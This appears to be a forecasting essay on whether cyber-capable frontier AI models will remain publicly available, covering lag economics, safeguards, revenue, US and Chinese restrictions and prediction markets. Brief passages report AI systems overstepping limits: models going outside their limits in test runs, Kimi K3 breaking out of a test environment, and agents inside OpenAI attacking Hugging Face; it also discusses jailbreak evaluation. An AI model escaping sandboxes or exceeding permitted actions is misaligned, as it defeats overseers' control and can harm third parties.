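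A long lag is worth much more to a state that wants the model for itself. But that state has to keep the model from defenders too, because a patch for an American bank also reaches a foreign target that runs the same software. To see when this might be worth the cost, take some invented numbers:

- Exclusive use gains the state 3 units of value a month.
- The public loses 2 units a month by not having the model.
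- Damage to trade and alliances costs 6 units once.
- When a follower catches up, defenders start patching and are exposed for three months, at 4 units a month.

The state gains a net 1 unit for each month of lag and has one-off losses of 18 units, so it breaks even at a lag of 18 months.

| Lag | Danger if released at once | Danger if withheld for three months | Net value of exclusive state use |
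|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 3 months | 2 months | −17 |
| 6 months | 3 months | 0 | −12 |
| 24 months | 3 months | 0 | +6 |

The result depends heavily on how much the state gains from exclusive use. If it gained 10 units a month instead of 3, it would break even after little more than two months. If it gained less than 2, it would never break even. An intelligence agency and a trade ministry could agree about the lag but disagree about the policy because they value exclusive use differently. The agency may also give almost no weight to the public's losses while counting its own gains in full.

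### What the example leaves out

The lag between models depends on the task. Kimi K3 came much closer to Mythos Preview at attacking a simulated network than at writing browser exploits, so a three-month restriction might be too long for attacks on weakly defended networks and too short for browser exploits.

Defenders also do not all finish patching in month 3. Some water companies may take years, so no plausible restriction would last until everyone had patched. Defenders who are not on the partner list cannot start using the model until it goes on sale, so a longer restriction can lengthen the patching time it is supposed to cover.

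The example also assumes a fixed lag, although withholding a model may slow followers who rely on distillation, and theft would speed them up. A state that knew the exact lag could give defenders access three months before rivals caught up and avoid most of the exposure, but people usually learn the length of the lag only after it ends.

Most importantly, a developer may not need to withhold the whole model. If it can reliably block the cyber functions, the public's loss falls from 2 units a month to perhaps 0.2, and a restriction on those functions can continue for years with little loss to the public. The model would then be more likely to stay generally available without its cyber functions.

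### Safeguards and the number of developers

Reliable safeguards make general availability more likely because they let officials accept the sale of a model whose full abilities worry them. The most useful evidence is how long skilled outsiders take to get serious help with a cyberattack from the model, and how much that help adds to what they could already do.

Simple counts of successful jailbreaks can mislead. Riegler and colleagues ran 225 automated attacks on each of two older models and had another AI model judge the answers. The judge rated Claude Sonnet 4 as compromised in 40% of attacks, but a person who read those answers found no usable harmful content in any of them. Manual review lowered GPT-4o's rate only from 61% to 46%. One person did all the manual review, and two automated graders using a stricter published rubric gave Claude rates of about 5% and 12%. Claude's true rate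 may therefore not be zero, but it was clearly far below 40%. A government that relied on the 40% figure might have withdrawn a fairly safe model.

The latest evidence on safeguards comes from CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company's misuse classifiers were not yet good enough for its newest model, and that he might extend the six-week delay if he was still dissatisfied in January. Anthropic also limited its own employees' use of the model. If his explanation is accurate, Anthropic withheld the whole model because its abilities had grown faster than the classifiers had improved. If Anthropic releases the model once the classifiers work, that would suggest that safeguards mostly affect timing, while repeated extensions would suggest that they can keep a model from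 the public for much longer.

Even if bad users are kept out, a model can do more than an honest user asked for. OpenAI reports progress on this problem. When testers left out the usual safety instructions, GPT-5.6 Cyber went outside its limits in 5.51% of graded runs and GPT-6 Cyber in 0.07%, according to International Business Times. Outsiders have not confirmed these figures. After the accidents of summer 2026, officials are likely to care about this problem as well as misuse.

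Strong models are also more likely to stay generally available if there are more developers at the frontier, because only one of them needs to put a capability on sale. If each had an independent 20% chance of doing so in a given year, the chance that at least one would is 36% with two developers and 67% with five. In practice the chances are not independent, because one government can put pressure on every developer in its country, so the number of governments the leading developers answer to also matters. A good measure of how many developers are at the frontier would be the number whose models can take over AISI's hardest simulated network. As of December, AISI had reported this only for OpenAI's models.

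### Revenue from public sales

A company that earns most of its money from the public has a strong reason to resist restrictions on who can use its models. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $65 billion in July 2026, according to *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*, published by the investment newsletter Weiss Ratings. In October the company made public its filing for a stock-market listing, which could value it at $1.5 to $2 trillion, according to The Korea Times' *Prediction market bets set the tone for Anthropic's much-awaited IPO* (2026).

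The June order cost little by comparison. At the July rate, all of Anthropic's sales over 19 days would total about $3.4 billion, and the loss must have been much smaller because its other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed on sale. A forecaster at FutureSearch estimated that the order mostly made the worst outcomes worse. His pessimistic estimate of Anthropic's valuation 90 days after listing recovered from about $627 billion towards $720 billion once the order ended, while his central estimate stayed near $1.1 trillion. These are one person's estimates, and the central one is well below the valuation later reported.

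Revenue can also make a company more willing to obey the government. The technology analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that the order could have a chilling effect, and that OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model for fear of losing billions. A company with large public sales has more to lose from a quarrel with the government, so it may accept a month's delay to avoid a longer ban.

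Weak revenue would threaten general availability in a different way. Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that the state should take over the two companies if investors abandon them. They want state ownership to serve the public interest, and it would not necessarily end public access, but it would remove the companies' commercial reason to resist restriction. The figure to watch in a listed company's accounts would be the share of revenue from ordinary customers rather than governments and vetted partners.

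### Legal powers and parallel restriction

The powers a government has already used predict availability better than the powers it only holds, because companies adjust to what they have seen. The June order makes further short interruptions more likely. It also showed how much a rule aimed only at foreigners can burden American customers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warns that a company that builds a model covered by such a rule into its internal tools may have to stop foreign employees from using it even indirectly, for example through an automated agent that passes on their requests.

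A new statute could favour either outcome. Amodei would like Congress to let a federal centre decide when a developer must pause training, and he prefers such pauses to limits on computing power. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, said in September that AI regulation would be a top priority if his party won a majority, which it then did in the midterm elections. A law with a public threshold and deadlines would probably make short delays common and long unexplained ones rarer. A law that let officials refuse a release without giving reasons would support the prediction of state control.

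If China and the United States both restricted strong models, the effect would be much larger than if only the United States did, because a lag of six months could become one of years. In the worked example, exclusive state use becomes worthwhile when the lag is that long. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, quote the analyst Charles Li, who thinks Beijing increasingly sees strong cyber models as strategic assets. They also report that Kimi K3 broke out of AISI's test environment, though it did not try to attack other companies' websites. Accidents like this give Chinese officials reasons to be careful regardless of US policy.

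China's final export rules will help predict whether strong models stay generally available, especially if the rules drop the automatic licence for published weights. The developers' behaviour will be a better predictor. If Moonshot and DeepSeek publish their next flagship models and independent tests find that those models are strong at hacking, restrictions in the United States will still limit availability only temporarily.

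### A damaging attack traced to a public model

A serious attack could change policy faster than any of these conditions, but only if it were clear which model the attackers had used and that they could not have succeeded without it. The evidence so far does not establish this. CrowdStrike linked attacks to DeepSeek's model, but it is not clear from those attacks how much the model helped the hackers.

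The effect would depend on the kind of model. A government could order a closed model off the market, as it did in June. After an attack with an open-weight model, it would probably act against the next release and the companies that host such models. The attack on Hugging Face in July came from agents inside OpenAI, and the response mostly concerned testing and training rather than who could be a customer.

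An attack could also strengthen the case for wider access. Hospitals attacked with a model they had been unable to get, for example, would have good reason to ask for it. In the short run, though, officials would be under more pressure to prevent another attack than to give potential victims access, so an attack traced to a model probably favours restriction.

### How the predictions have fared

| Prediction | Result by early December 2026 |
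|---|---|
| The public will never again have the best model (forum contributor, April) | Right about cyber functions, doubtful for the rest |
| New models will pass from agencies to defenders, then to vetted firms, then to everyone (Leicht, spring) | Partly right |
| Chinese followers are 6 to 9 months behind (Leicht, spring) | Close to later measurements |
| Models like Mythos Preview will be widely available in 6 to 12 months (Cheng and colleagues, May) | Undecided until May 2027 |
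| The dispute over Fable 5 will end within 48 hours and recur six weeks later (Linthicum, 16 June) | Wrong on both counts |
| A US government AI project will be under way by 2027 or 2028 (Aschenbrenner, 2024) | Undecided |

The claim about the best model has held for eight months by the standard the contributor set in advance, which was that a public version with reduced abilities, alongside a guarded full version, would count in favour of the prediction. Fable 5, which is the same model as Mythos 5 with more safeguards, has been on sale to anyone since July, and Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra followed. For programming or research, the public has therefore often had the best model that any company had announced.

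Eight months is still far too short a period to support the claim "never". A single unrestricted release of the best model would refute it, and the contributor accepted that this might happen briefly if a company with a very different policy took the lead. Other participants said that developers had always kept better models internally than the ones they sold. If so, the public did not have the best model before April 2026 either, and the change was that a company acknowledged this and gave safety as its reason.

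Leicht predicted the order of the stages better than their effect on ordinary customers. As he expected, officials chose GPT-5.6 Sol's first users, and vetted defenders get the strongest cyber functions. But he also expected most people to get new models months late and only through limited products such as chatbots. Anthropic instead put Fable 5 on sale to everyone at a price per token on the day it announced the model, and OpenAI opened Astra to ordinary customers soon after its first users. Anthropic's delay in November is closer to what he described, although the company chose the delay itself.

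Linthicum's forecast failed because the talks took another two weeks, and no second order against Anthropic has become public. He was right that the government would stay interested after one settlement, as its later threats to use export controls show.

### What forecasters expected

Prediction markets were fairly accurate about the June order. On 15 June, CryptoSlate's *Claude Fable 5 restored for US customers by…?* reported a price of 78.5% on Polymarket, a betting site, for access returning by 1 July. By 24 June, Orrery's *Will Claude Fable 5 be restored for US customers by June 30?* showed a 41% chance, while its *Will Claude Fable 5 be restored for US customers by August 31?* showed 93%. Access returned on 1 July. The 30 June market had only about $5,800 on offer, so a small bet could have moved its price, but few traders seem to have expected a lasting ban.

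Forecasts about longer-term state control vary much more. On Kalshi, another betting site, the chance that the US government would take operational control of an AI company or project before 2030 was 37% on 18 March (PredictMarketCap, 2026) and 40% on 7 June (Octagon AI), so the announcement of Mythos Preview between those dates had little lasting effect. The price fell from 43% to 34% on 16 April and returned to 43% two days later, for no reason that Octagon AI could find, so a change of a few points in this market means very little.

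Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) had a much lower figure than Manifold's *Will a top US AI lab be nationalized by 2030?*, where people bet play money:

| Event | Site | Date of forecast | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| US control of an AI company or project before 2029 | Metaculus | October 2025 | 20% |
| The same | Metaculus | 4 June 2026 | 23% |
| Nationalisation of a top US developer by 2030 | Manifold | February 2025 | 42% |
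| The same | Manifold | 19 June 2026 | 65% |
| US law, rule or order requiring safety checks before 20 January 2029 | Metaculus | October 2025 | 25% |
| US–China agreement to limit frontier AI before 2029 | Metaculus | 4 June 2026 | 9% |

The 65% figure comes from 39 forecasters a week after the export order, when the subject was in the news. The Metaculus figure predates the order and has an earlier deadline, so the two are not directly comparable. But these differences hardly seem large enough to explain the 42-point gap.

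Manifold's *Will the US require a license to develop frontier AI models* stood at 44% on 19 April 2026. Metaculus' *Will the United States government have formal veto power* (2025) put the chance of a formal veto over deployment before 2028 at 10%. In September 2024, a related Manifold question put the chance of US export controls on frontier models by 2028 at 74%. The June order was such a control in substance, but it may not meet the question's terms because it was a letter to one company and lasted only 18 days.

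The forecasting question closest to general availability is Manifold's *Will a government mandate restrict access to an OpenAI or xAI model*. On 17 June, its few traders put the chance of this happening before 2027 at 40%. The limits on GPT-5.6 Sol do not count, because OpenAI agreed to the government's request without being legally required to. No qualifying order is public so far, so the answer will probably be no, even though the government influenced who could use an OpenAI model.

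The same difficulty affects nearly all these figures. A state can restrict a model without owning its developer, so a forecast about ownership tells readers fairly little about whether the public will be able to buy strong models. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* warns that the word "nationalisation" can hide as much as it explains. Participants in a workshop held by the think tank IAPS distinguished between kinds of government involvement. In IAPS's *The US Government’s Role in Advanced AI Development*, they gave a government-led consortium a 14% chance of building a very advanced system called AIR-10, but a nationalised private company only 4%.

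### Observations that should change a reader's mind

Several things that could happen in 2027 would make lasting state control more likely:

- The US government keeps a new model from general sale for more than six months, even though independent testers find its safeguards strong.
- A developer openly refuses a pre-release review and receives an export order, and a court upholds it.
- Beijing ends automatic licences for published weights, and the leading Chinese developers stop publishing their flagships.
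- No open-weight model can write working browser exploits by April 2027, a year after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

Other events would support the view that restrictions are temporary:

- An open-weight model matches Mythos Preview at both network attacks and browser exploits by spring 2027.
- Anthropic releases its delayed model early in the year, with limits only on dangerous uses.
- A developer declines the review and sells its model without interference.
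- Anthropic or OpenAI lets ordinary customers write exploits because rivals' models already can.

A new partner list or a rumour of a stronger secret model should change few minds, since both are likely under either view. The release of another model with its cyber functions blocked would be only slightly more informative. It would be evidence against the prediction that states will keep whole models for themselves, but it wouldn't show how long the public must wait for the blocked functions.
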